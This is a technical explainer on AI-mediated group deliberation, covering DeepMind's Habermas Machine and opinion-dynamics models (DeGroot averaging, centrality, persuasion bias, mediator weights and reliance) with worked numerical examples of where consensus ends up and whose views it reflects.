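# What AI-Mediated Deliberation Converges To and Whose Influence It Amplifies

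## How an AI mediator works and what it means for a group to converge

AI-mediated deliberation is group discussion conducted through an AI system. Participants give the system their views on a question, the system writes a summary or a proposed common statement, the group reacts to it, and the system writes again. An AI mediator is any system that takes in a group's views in this way and returns a text to the group.

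Interest in AI mediators comes largely from the difficulty of deliberating in large groups. Citizens' assemblies, in which a sample of the public meets to work through a policy question, usually have between 50 and 200 members, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. Open consultations are open to everyone but produce little real exchange between participants. A language model can summarise thousands of contributions at very little extra cost for each one.

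Whoever writes the summary has some influence over what the group learns about its own views, and that influence can build up over several rounds. Opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people's opinions change as they hear one another's, can be used to work out where the group's opinions end up and whose starting views they reflect.

Some systems aim for something other than a single text. On the platform Pol.is, participants vote on one another's short statements and software groups the people who vote alike, producing a map of agreement and disagreement. Researchers in generative social choice, which combines language models with voting theory, look for a slate of statements that represents a population proportionally. *Habermolt* (2026) compares these approaches and describes them all as limited by the need for people to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It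 proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a well-documented AI mediator that aims to produce a single text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. It uses a format that professional mediators call a caucus, in which the mediator deals with each party in private and then makes a proposal to all of them. Participants never talk to each other directly.

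A group usually has five members and works through three questions in about an hour. Before and after the session, everyone rates their position on each question from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". During the session, each person has five minutes per question to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words on, for example, whether to lower the voting age to 16.

A generative model drafts 16 candidate statements from those opinions. It is a version of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, that the team trained further on group statements earlier participants had rated highly. A much smaller language model, the personalised reward model, uses a person's opinion to score how much they would agree with each candidate. The team trained it on real participants' rankings, broken down into pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, a person prefers statement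 A to statement B with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is the score, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Sorting each group member's scores gives their predicted ranking of all 16 candidates.

A simulated election then picks one of the candidate statements using the Schulze method, which compares them in pairs. A statement wins outright if more people prefer it than the alternative in every pairing. If the results form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory. Near-duplicates do not split the vote under this rule, which matters when all the candidates come from the same model and many are nearly identical.

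Each simulated election produces one winning draft, so the system repeats the procedure to give the group a choice, normally of four drafts according to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer that draws on the paper's supplementary material. The participants then rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner. Each person writes a private critique of the winning draft. The generative model uses the original opinions, the critiques and the winning statement to write new drafts, which go through the same simulated election and real vote. Finally, the participants choose between the initial winner and the revised one. The process stopped after one revision in the *Science* study, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that it could continue for more rounds.

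Participants make the final decision, but only on drafts that have already come through a simulated election based on predictions of how they would vote. A draft also doesn't have to be a midpoint between the participants' opinions. In one session on compulsory voting, which the explainer takes from the supplement, the winning statement proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, an idea none of the participants had raised.

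### The loop in numbers

To work out where a loop like this ends, modellers represent each participant's opinion on a question as a number, usually between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). They also represent the mediator's text as a number, the position it conveys. This is a drastic simplification. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (Araújo, 2026) instead models a summary as conveying a spread of positions, so that a "both sides" digest has two. But a single number is enough to define the terms.

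Two quantities describe the mediator's part. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use both in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a model of AI systems that train on the beliefs of a population and feed their output back to it. The mediator weights, α, are how much each participant's view counts in what the mediator writes; they add up to 1. Reliance, β, is how much a participant's next opinion depends on the mediator's output. If participants hear only the mediator, as in a caucus, one round looks like this:

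a(t) = α₁x₁(t) + α₂x₂(t) + … + αₙxₙ(t)

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ)·xᵢ(t) + βᵢ·a(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is participant i's opinion in round t and a(t) is the mediator's output. In the fuller model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people also listen to each other, and part of the old output carries over into the new one. The Habermas Machine also has some carry-over, because the previous winning statement is one of the inputs to the revision.

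Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are discussing compulsory voting and start with opinions of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The mediator gives Ann's view half the weight, perhaps because she writes more, and Ben's and Cara's a quarter each. All three have a reliance of 0.5.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.575 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Cara | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
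| Mediator's output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The distance to 0.5 halves every round. A fixed point is a set of opinions that another round leaves unchanged, and a consensus is a fixed point at which everyone holds the same opinion. This group converges to a consensus at 0.5, although the plain average of the starting opinions is 0.4.

Final influence is the share of the final opinion that comes from one participant's starting opinion. Here each participant's final influence equals their mediator weight, so the group ends at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. That holds only because all three rely on the mediator equally. If Ann's reliance alone drops to 0.25, the group ends at 0.6 and her final influence rises from a half to two thirds. In this simple version, final influence is proportional to mediator weight divided by reliance (α/β), so relying less on the mediator gives a participant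 more influence over the others. This is because the sum of (αᵢ/βᵢ)·xᵢ never changes. One round adds αᵢ·(a − xᵢ) for each participant, and these terms sum to zero.

A group can reach a fixed point without reaching consensus. If Ann and Cara never move, Ben settles at about 0.53, between them, and further rounds change nothing. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) shows the same pattern in a model where some people hold out and others compromise. Whenever consensus fails, everyone who compromises ends up between the positions of people who never move. *Convergence Analysis of Weighted Median Opinion Dynamics with Higher-Order Effects* (2026) covers groups in which every member keeps a fixed inner position and adjusts only what they express. Such a group has exactly one fixed point, which is a consensus if all the inner positions are the same.

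In the simulations of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), an AI system altered the opinions that people passed on. When the alteration was non-linear, some individuals kept changing their minds indefinitely, even though the group's average opinion became stable. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that individual opinions have settled.

Araújo points out that older models of media influence usually treat the media as a fixed outside source. An AI mediator instead computes its signal from the group's current opinions, returns it to the group, and computes it again after the group responds.

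Nobody sets α by hand in the Habermas Machine. Each participant has an equal vote in the simulated election, but the effective weights also depend on which candidates the generative model drafts and how well the reward model predicts each person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English, whose views would then get less weight without anyone intending it. To estimate the weights afterwards, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues converted each text into a vector, measured its position along the line from "no, I disagree" to "yes, I agree", and fitted the group statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions.

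### Agreeing on a text and agreeing in belief

The models describe what people believe, whereas the Habermas Machine is designed to produce a statement that people will endorse. Its designers say explicitly that endorsement and belief can differ. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues suggest that a participant may back a group statement as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", without agreeing with all of it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues take their notion of common ground from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. By that definition, "we agree on X and disagree on Y" is an acceptable group statement.

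Ann, Ben and Cara could all endorse the sentence "Turnout matters, but we are divided over fines" in the first round and stay at 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Their reliance in the model would then be zero, because the new text did not change their opinions. The session on compulsory voting was a milder case, since it ended with a winning statement but one of the five participants was still on the other side. Because people can endorse a statement without changing their opinions, the *Science* study measured the two separately. Participants rated and ranked the statements during the session, and rated their own positions before and after it.

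This distinction affects how to interpret any claim that a mediator "produced consensus". Votes on drafts are evidence about wording, so testing the models' predictions requires comparing participants' positions before and after deliberation. Even those positions are self-reported, and people may report views slightly more agreeable than the ones they hold.

### Two meanings of informed opinion

For a question of fact, the natural standard for judging a group's consensus is the best estimate anyone could make from everything the participants privately know. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each person starts with one private signal, equal to the true value plus an independent error that averages zero. The signals are equally reliable, so the best estimate is their plain average. The learning gap is the distance between this average and the group's eventual consensus.

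Suppose the three numbers had been estimates of the share of non-voters who would vote if they faced a fine. The benchmark is then the plain average, 0.4, and the group ends at 0.5, so the learning gap is 0.1. But unequal weights can be appropriate. If Ann had studied the matter and the others were guessing, the plain average would be the wrong benchmark, and giving her half the weight might be about right.

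Whether the government *should* fine non-voters is a policy question with no true value for errors to scatter around, so averaging people's first impressions does not bring the group closer to a correct answer. The usual standard is the view people would hold after balanced information and discussion. The best-known attempt to measure it is Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin originated in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers poll a random sample, send its members balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of moderated small groups and sessions with competing experts, and then ask the original questions again. The changes in their answers are supposed to show what the wider public would conclude if it had the same chance to learn and engage. Stanford recommends the method for issues on which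 the public knows little or has not yet faced the trade-offs.

This standard is harder to apply, because nobody can calculate the result from the starting opinions. Someone has to run the process, and the result is only as good as the briefing and the sample. The standard also requires informed participants, but the Habermas Machine does no fact-checking, and its makers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. A group could converge perfectly, with every member weighted equally, and still be far from what its members would think if they knew more.

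Many real questions mix the two. People who disagree about fines may disagree partly about whether fines work.

### What can fix the end point

Four things can determine where the loop ends: the information people bring, who listens to whom, whether anyone refuses to move, and the mediator.

If every participant had the same final influence, the group would end at the plain average of its starting opinions, and only the participants' information would affect the result. Who listens to whom can make that influence unequal. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) shows that when people repeatedly average the views of those they listen to, a participant's final influence equals their centrality, which is higher when the people who listen to them are themselves widely heard. A caucus removes the effect of listening patterns during the session, but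 the effect returns as soon as participants discuss the drafts among themselves.

Stubbornness, λ, is how strongly a participant stays tied to their starting opinion. A stubborn minority can have influence far out of proportion to its size. If only Cara never moves from 0, the group's only fixed point is 0, and Ann and Ben converge to it even though the mediator gives Cara just a quarter of the weight.

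The mediator influences the group through how much weight it gives each participant and how much people rely on it. It may also have a lean, a position it favours in what it writes regardless of what the group said. A constant lean has much the same effect as adding a participant who never changes their opinion.

It can be hard to tell from the outcome which of these causes produced it. The group ended at 0.6 because the mediator gave Ann half the weight and she relied on it less than the others did. It would have ended at the same place if everyone had relied on the mediator equally and it had given Ann two thirds of the weight. Full agreement does not rule out distortion either. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that persistent disagreement is the usual sign of trouble in models with stubborn participants, whereas in their own model everyone reaches a single consensus and the distortion lies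 in whose information went into it.

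## What repeated averaging converges to without a mediator

A group can reach a distorted consensus without AI because its members listen to some people more than others. Measuring what an AI mediator adds or removes therefore requires knowing where the group would have ended up on its own. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate the learning gap twice, once with the AI system and once for the same people averaging one another's views. The second calculation uses a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974.

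### DeGroot's model

In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's current opinions, usually including their own. The weights stay the same from round to round. In matrix notation:

p(t+1) = Tp(t)

Here p(t) is the list of everyone's opinions in round t, and T is a table with one row and one column per person. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to j's opinion, and Tᵢᵢ is the weight i gives to their own. Each row adds up to 1. The sum of column j is the total weight everyone gives to j's opinion, which can be much more or much less than 1.

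Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara discuss a new question without a mediator. Ann gives half her weight to her own opinion and a quarter each to Ben's and Cara's. Ben and Cara each give half to Ann and half to themselves, and never hear each other.

| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cara | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ben starts at 1 and the other two at 0.

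| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

The group converges to 0.25, although the plain average of the starting opinions is one third.

Averaging is reasonable in the first round. If everyone holds an independent estimate with normally distributed errors, a careful statistician would also take a weighted average, giving more weight to the more reliable estimates. According to Golub and Jackson, the rule becomes naive in later rounds, when people keep applying it to opinions that already reflect one another's. Wolitzky (2022) adds in the lecture notes *The DeGroot Learning Model* that the numbers can represent tastes or positions on an issue as well as beliefs about facts, so the model also covers policy questions.

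### Why the group agrees

Two conditions together guarantee a consensus. The first is that the group is strongly connected, meaning a chain of listening leads from every member to every other. Ann, Ben and Cara meet this condition. For example, Ben doesn't listen to Cara directly, but he listens to Ann, who listens to Cara.

This forces agreement because opinions cannot settle while people still disagree. If they disagree, at least one person with the lowest opinion must listen to someone with a higher one, because otherwise no chain of listening would lead out of the group holding the lowest opinion. That person's next average would then be above the lowest opinion, so their opinion would move.

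The second condition, aperiodicity, rules out endless cycling. Two people who each adopt the other's opinion outright will swap opinions forever. Wolitzky gives a three-person version, in which the first person listens only to the other two and they listen only to the first. If their opinions start at 1, 0 and 0, they move to 0, 1 and 1, then back again. A group is aperiodic if the lengths of its loops of listening have no common divisor greater than 1. Wolitzky's group is not aperiodic, because all its loops have even lengths. A strongly connected group always converges if it is aperiodic. If it is not, its opinions fail to settle from almost any starting point, according to the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025).

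This requirement is mild in practice. One person who gives some weight to their own opinion is enough to meet it, because that creates a loop of length 1.

Connection is the condition more likely to fail. Two camps that never hear each other will each reach their own consensus. If only one camp listens to the other, the camp that doesn't listen decides the outcome for both, much as Cara did in the earlier example when only she refused to move. The weights may also change as opinions do. In a variant Wolitzky describes, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own, so a group that starts out connected can split into several camps, each with its own consensus.

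### Whose opinions the consensus reflects

The consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, where each person's weight is their centrality, s. The centralities add up to 1 and depend only on who listens to whom.

Golub and Jackson derive them in one step. Letting the group talk for one round before starting the clock can't change where it ends up. The weighted average of the opinions must therefore be the same before and after a round, whatever those opinions are: sp = sTp for every p, and so s = sT. In the language of linear algebra, s is the left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1, which just means a row of numbers that stays the same when multiplied by T. Written out for one person:

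sⱼ = s₁T₁ⱼ + s₂T₂ⱼ + … + sₙTₙⱼ

A person's centrality is the attention they receive from others, weighted by each listener's centrality. Google's PageRank measures the importance of web pages in much the same way, using links instead of attention.

For the trio, Ann's equation is s_A = 0.5s_A + 0.5s_B + 0.5s_C, so her centrality equals Ben's and Cara's combined. Because the three centralities sum to 1, hers is 0.5. Ben's equation is s_B = 0.25s_A + 0.5s_B, which gives 0.25, and Cara's centrality is the same. Since only Ben started at 1, the group ends at 0.25.

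The learning gap here is one third minus 0.25, or about 0.08. If Ann had been the one to start at 1, the group would have ended at 0.5 and the gap would have been twice as large. In this network the gap is always a sixth of the distance between Ann's starting opinion and the midpoint of Ben's and Cara's. The gap is zero when she starts at that midpoint, so a group that ends at the plain average once may still have members with very unequal influence.

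People can raise their centrality by listening less to others. If Ben gives 0.75 to his own opinion and only 0.25 to Ann's, his centrality rises from 0.25 to 0.4 and the group ends at 0.4. In the mediated loop, too, relying less on the mediator gave a participant more influence over the others. Whether Ben's added influence helps the group depends on whether he knows more than the others. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) studies people who, one at a time, reset their self-confidence to the level that makes their own final estimate most precise, given how confident everyone else is.

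Influence is equal only if every column of T also adds up to 1, so that everyone receives as much attention as they give. In the trio, Ann's column adds up to 1.5 and the others to 0.75. If Ben and Cara both cut their weight on Ann to 0.25 and kept 0.75 for themselves, all three columns would add up to 1. Each person would have a centrality of one third, and the group would end at the plain average.

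When all listening is mutual and everyone splits their attention equally among their contacts, a person's centrality is proportional to their number of contacts. Suppose one person in a group of 1,000 has 500 contacts and everyone else has 10. The popular person has 500 of the 10,490 contacts counted across all members, and so a final influence of about 4.8%, compared with about 0.1% for each of the others.

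All this assumes that everyone starts with an opinion. In another variant that Wolitzky describes, only some people do, and the rest form one when an opinion first reaches them. Each early opinion-holder's influence then depends roughly on how many people they reach before the other early opinion-holders do.

### How fast disagreement disappears

In the trio, the gap between Ben and Cara halves every round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. Each round, Ben and Cara both average their own opinion with Ann's. Ann's half is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract Cara's new opinion from Ben's, which leaves half the old gap.

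The factor of 0.5 is the second eigenvalue of T. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one round multiplies a particular pattern of opinions. The largest is always 1 and belongs to the pattern in which everyone agrees, because averaging leaves agreement unchanged. In the trio, the pattern "Ben above, Cara equally far below, Ann in the middle" has an eigenvalue of 0.5. The remaining eigenvalue is 0 and belongs to the gap between Ann and the midpoint of the other two. That gap vanishes in one round, so Ann reaches 0.25 immediately and stays there.

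The second eigenvalue, λ₂, is the largest in absolute value after the 1. It measures the speed of the whole process because its pattern is the last disagreement to fade. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, use it to calculate a halving time for disagreement:

halving time = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a halving time of one round. At 0.9 it is about 6.6 rounds, and at 0.99 about 69.

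Groups converge slowly when they contain subgroups whose members listen mostly to each other, or when only a few weak links connect one part of the group to another. Homophily slows convergence because it leads people to listen mostly to others like themselves. Golub and Jackson point out that a slow group's end point may be irrelevant, since the facts may change before the group reaches it.

A short deliberation can also end long before opinions reach the fixed point. If λ₂ is 0.9, two rounds of discussion leave 81% of the slowest-decaying disagreement in place, so the fixed point describes only where opinions are heading.

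### When a large group finds the truth

Golub and Jackson ask when this kind of naive averaging brings a large group to the right answer. As in the learning-gap calculation, everyone starts with an independent, unbiased estimate of a true value. Each group then talks until it reaches consensus. Golub and Jackson call a sequence of larger and larger groups "wise" if the consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth with probability approaching 1. This happens if and only if the largest final influence of any member shrinks to zero as the groups grow.

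The proof is a version of the law of large numbers. The consensus is correct on average, so its accuracy depends on its variance, which is the sum of each person's squared influence times the variance of their error. If the most influential person keeps an influence of s₁ and their error has variance σ², the consensus has a variance of at least s₁²σ², however many other people join. In the other direction, an opinion between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4, and the squared influences can't add up to more than s₁. The variance of the consensus is therefore at most s₁/4, which goes to zero when s₁ does.

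A group in which everyone weights everyone equally meets the condition. Each of the n members has an influence of 1/n, and the group reaches the plain average of its starting opinions after one round.

A network shaped like Ann's fails because her influence doesn't shrink as the network grows. Suppose it grows to 1,001 people. Ann still gives half her weight to herself and splits the other half equally among 1,000 followers, each of whom gives half to Ann and half to themselves. Ann's influence is still 0.5, and each follower's is 0.0005. If everyone's estimate is equally reliable, the consensus is only about as accurate as the plain average of four people's estimates. Adding another million followers would barely improve it, because half of Ann's error always remains.

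Giving Ann less weight doesn't necessarily fix this. In Golub and Jackson's general version of the example, the leader's influence is the weight each follower gives the leader, divided by the sum of that weight and the total weight the leader gives the followers. If each follower gives Ann 1% and she gives them 1% in total, her influence is still 0.5. If she gives them 50% instead, it falls to about 0.02. To satisfy the condition, her influence would have to keep falling towards zero as the group grew.

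Counting a person's direct listeners can be a misleading measure of their influence too. In another of their examples, people stand in a line, and each gives most of their weight to the person ahead and a little to the person behind. The person at the front gives most of their weight to themselves. If "most" is 90%, the front person's influence approaches 89% in a long line, even though only one other person listens to them directly. Everyone else hears the front person's opinion through the people in between.

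Golub and Jackson identify two properties that together guarantee wisdom. The first, balance, is that no small group receives vastly more attention than it gives. Ann's network of 1,001 violates this, since her followers give her a total weight of 500 and she gives them 0.5. The second is that small groups spread their attention widely enough that, above a certain size, they always give some minimum weight to any set that includes nearly everyone. The line shows that balance alone is not enough, because it satisfies balance but violates the second property, since the people near the front hear only their immediate neighbours.

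These conditions allow different parts of a large society to have different opinion leaders, provided the parts have some connection and no small set of people gets a lasting share of everyone's attention. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a paper on how discussion before a vote affects the outcome, likewise summarises the condition as sufficiently diffuse long-run influence.

The theorem depends heavily on the errors being independent. If everyone has read the same mistaken article, part of their error is shared, and no distribution of influence will average it away. The theorem also concerns very large groups. In a session with five participants, someone always has at least a fifth of the influence, and even a consensus that weights everyone equally contains a fifth of each person's error. The theorem is more relevant to a consultation with thousands of contributors, where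 equal influence could make the consensus very accurate and a single dominant voice could lose most of the benefit of what the others know.

On policy questions, centrality still determines how much each person's starting position counts, but whether that is acceptable is a question of fairness.

### Counting the same information twice

Ann ends up with half the influence even though nobody believes she is better informed. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) trace this kind of influence to persuasion bias, in which people fail to account for the possibility that what they hear is a repetition and treat it as new information. Influence then depends on how well connected someone is as well as how accurate they are.

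The trio makes this mistake from the second round on. In round 1, Ann moves from 0 to 0.25 only because she has heard Ben. In round 2, Ben gives her 0.25 half the weight in his new opinion, as if it were fresh evidence, even though his own starting opinion caused the whole increase. Cara similarly counts Ann's starting opinion in round 1 and again in round 2, when it still makes up half of what Ann reports.

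A more careful participant could avoid this. Suppose Cara knows how Ann weights people and that she and Ann both started at 0. When Ann reports 0.25, Cara can work out that this is a quarter of Ben's starting opinion, so Ben started at 1. Ben can work out Cara's starting opinion in the same way, and Ann heard both of theirs directly. After two rounds, all three could calculate the plain average of one third and stop.

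This works only because the network is tiny and everyone knows its structure. In a large one, participants would have to trace every route by which information might have reached them, which Golub and Jackson regard as infeasible. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* notes that some patterns of who observes whom prevent even perfectly rational people from learning the truth, and that people who see only one another's choices can all end up copying the first few to choose.

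Persuasion bias does no harm to the final opinion when everyone's information is repeated equally. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, illustrate this with two networks of four people. In one, the people form a circle and each listens to both neighbours. The model predicts that each will have 25% of the influence, so the group gets the right answer even though everyone is double-counting. In the other, the listening is uneven:

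| Person | Listens to | Number of listeners | Predicted final influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 38% |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 4 | 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 36% |

Everyone also listens to themselves and gives equal weight to each person they hear. Persons 3 and 4 have the same number of listeners, but person 4 has almost twice the influence because one of person 4's listeners is person 1, whom everyone hears. Person 3 listens to the whole group but gains little influence by doing so. In Brandts and colleagues' laboratory experiment, participants' estimates moved towards these predictions.

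DeMarzo and colleagues proved that in a group of fixed size, naive averaging uses everyone's information correctly if and only if exact balance holds. Golub and Jackson call this a knife-edge condition because almost no real group will meet it. They show that a large group can come very close to the truth without exact balance, as long as nobody's influence stays large as the group grows.

In a version of the model that Wolitzky describes, DeMarzo and colleagues let people give less weight to others as the discussion goes on. This doesn't correct for repetition if everyone reduces that weight at the same rate. The centralities stay the same, because each round is just a smaller step in the same direction. The group moves toward the same consensus more slowly, and may stop short of it if the weight falls too quickly.

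DeMarzo and colleagues show that persuasion bias also causes opinions on many separate issues to line up along a single left–right spectrum. In the simple case of the trio, Ann is in the middle on every issue after one round, with Ben and Cara at equal distances on either side. Someone who surveyed the three at that point would find a single line of division running through all their opinions, even if their starting positions on the different issues were unrelated.

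### Fast agreement is no sign of accuracy

Speed depends on the second eigenvalue and accuracy on the centralities, and neither determines the other. Golub and Jackson show this with four kinds of group. The numbers below are for groups of 1,000 people, who in the slow cases keep 99% of the weight on their own opinion.

| Who listens to whom | Largest final influence | Second eigenvalue | Time for disagreement to halve |
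|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone weights everyone equally | 0.001 | 0 | Full agreement after one round |
| Everyone listens only to one person | 1 | 0 | Full agreement after one round |
| Everyone keeps 99% and spreads 1% equally over the group | 0.001 | 0.99 | 69 rounds |
| Everyone keeps 99% and gives 1% to one person | 1 | 0.99 | 69 rounds |

An observer who saw only how quickly the first two groups agreed could not tell which had pooled the information of 1,000 people and which had copied one person's guess.

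A change that makes a group more accurate can also make it slower to agree. When Ben and Cara cut their weight on Ann to 0.25, the three gained equal influence, but the trio's second eigenvalue rose from 0.5 to 0.75. The gap between them now takes about 2.4 rounds to halve instead of one. After four rounds it is still 0.32, compared with 0.06 in the original network. A facilitator who stopped both discussions then might well conclude that the original group had done better because its members are closer together, but they are converging to the wrong number. Ann's network of 1,001 people has the same second eigenvalue as the original trio, so its disagreement also halves every round, even though it discards nearly all the information its members brought.

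When Yazici and colleagues had language models discuss topics in networks, disagreement shrank at close to the rate the second eigenvalue predicts, but the models mostly did not end up at the centrality-weighted average of their starting opinions. Predicting the speed of convergence correctly therefore doesn't confirm that the averaging model describes the group.

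## Adding a mediator that averages the group

In a network like Ann, Ben and Cara's, Ben learns Cara's opinion only through Ann. A mediator that summarised all three opinions would pass Cara's to him directly, which could reduce Ann's influence. But if it summarised what people think after they have listened to Ann, it would also repeat her opinion. Acemoglu and colleagues work out which effect is larger by adding a mediator to DeGroot's model. Their equations describe AI systems that retrain on opinions those systems have influenced, but they also fit a mediator that repeatedly summarises the same group.

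### The two update rules

As in the simple loop, the mediator averages the group's current opinions using the mediator weights, α. It then mixes this average, m(t), with its previous output:

a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·m(t)

The persistence, ρ, is the share of the mediator's old output carried into each new round. The mediator updates more slowly as ρ rises, from starting almost afresh each round at 0.1 to making only small revisions at 0.9.

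Participants mix the usual DeGroot average with the mediator's output, in proportions that depend on their reliance, β:

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ)·(Tᵢ₁p₁(t) + … + Tᵢₙpₙ(t)) + βᵢ·a(t)

In the opening round, participants haven't yet seen any output from the mediator, so they average only one another's opinions, p(1) = Tp(0). The mediator's first output is the weighted average of the starting opinions, a(1) = αp(0). This is the only round in which the mediator averages opinions that nobody else in the group has influenced.

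A group that would reach a consensus without the mediator also reaches one with it, as long as ρ is strictly between 0 and 1, at least one person relies on the mediator, and nobody relies on it completely. A mediator can also create a consensus between two camps that never hear each other. If it gives weight to both camps and people in both rely on it, opinions can pass between them through its output.

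### Where the group ends up

The consensus is again a weighted average of the starting opinions:

p** = (α + zT)p(0) / (1 + z1), where z = (1 − ρ)α(I − (I − Diag(β))T)⁻¹

Here α is a row of n weights, Diag(β) is a matrix with everyone's reliance on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. The 1 in z1 is a column of ones, so z1 is the sum of the entries of z.

The formula comes from the same reasoning as centrality, with the mediator as an extra member of the network. If w is the mediator's weight and v is the row of participants' weights, a round leaves the weighted average unchanged when:

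w = ρw + vβ

v = (1 − ρ)wα + v(I − Diag(β))T

If the entries of v add up to 1, the first equation gives w = vβ/(1 − ρ), where vβ is the participants' average reliance, weighted by v. In round 1, the mediator's output is αp(0) and the participants' opinions are Tp(0), so applying the weights gives a consensus of (w·αp(0) + vTp(0))/(w + 1). Dividing the numerator and denominator by w and setting z = v/w gives the formula.

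The inverse matrix is easier to understand as a sum. If everyone's reliance is 0.5 and ρ is also 0.5, the participants' final influences are:

½α + ¼αT + ⅛αT² + …

The first term is the weight the mediator gives each person. The second term passes that weight to the people that person listens to, and each later term passes it one step further. Someone can therefore have a lot of influence over a mediator that gives them little direct weight, because they influence the people it summarises.

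When people rely very little on the mediator, the later terms dominate. Repeatedly multiplying by T turns any set of weights into the centralities, so the group ends up where it would have without a mediator. When people rely on it almost completely, only the first two terms remain, and the final influences approach (α + (1 − ρ)αT)/(2 − ρ). The mediator weights then dominate, but the network still has some effect because people talked for one round before they saw the mediator's first output.

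### A majority and a minority

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the formula to a population with a majority and a minority. The size ratio, π, is the majority's size divided by the minority's. Homophily, h, is how many times more likely a person is to be connected to a given member of their own group than to a given member of the other.

Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority and homophily is 3. For a majority member, the people in their own group are twice as numerous and each is three times as likely to be a contact, so they get six times the weight of the minority:

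| | Weight on the majority | Weight on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority member | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| Minority member | 2/5 | 3/5 |

If the majority starts at 1 and the minority at 0, the consensus equals the majority's total influence. The efficient answer in this model is the plain average of everyone's starting opinions, 0.667. Without a mediator, the group ends at 14/19, or 0.737, so the learning gap is 0.070. The majority gains influence because minority members listen to the majority far more than majority members listen to the minority.

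Now add a mediator that weights the groups by population, giving the majority two thirds. Reliance and persistence are both 0.5.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 0.857 | 0.729 | 0.700 | 0.691 |
| Minority | 0 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.676 | 0.691 |
| Mediator's output | – | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.690 | 0.691 |

The mediator's first output is exactly right. But in the same round, conversation moves the minority 0.4 towards the majority and the majority only 0.143 towards the minority, which raises the population's average opinion to 0.705. The mediator then averages these new opinions, so its output drifts upwards even though its weights match the population. The mediator still reduces the learning gap from 0.070 to 0.025.

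If α is now the majority's share of the mediator weights, the consensus is (35α + 14)/54. This is a weighted average that puts about 65% of the weight on α and 35% on the majority's centrality.

| Majority's mediator weight | Consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| 0.667 | 0.691 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.843 | 0.176 |
| No mediator | 0.737 | 0.070 |

Giving the two groups equal weight makes the result slightly worse than having no mediator. To reach 0.667 exactly, the mediator must give the majority a weight of about 0.63, a little less than its share of the population, to offset the extra influence the majority gains through conversation. Any majority weight between 0.52 and 0.737 improves on having no mediator. The upper limit equals the majority's centrality, because a mediator that gives the majority the influence it already has changes nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues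 prove that a range of helpful weights always exists when the homophily, group sizes and reliance are known.

The same mediator has very different effects depending on how much people rely on it:

| Reliance | Consensus if α = 0.5 | Consensus if α = 0.667 | Consensus if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| 0.1 | 0.682 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.691 | 0.843 |
| 0.9 | 0.548 | 0.681 | 0.867 |

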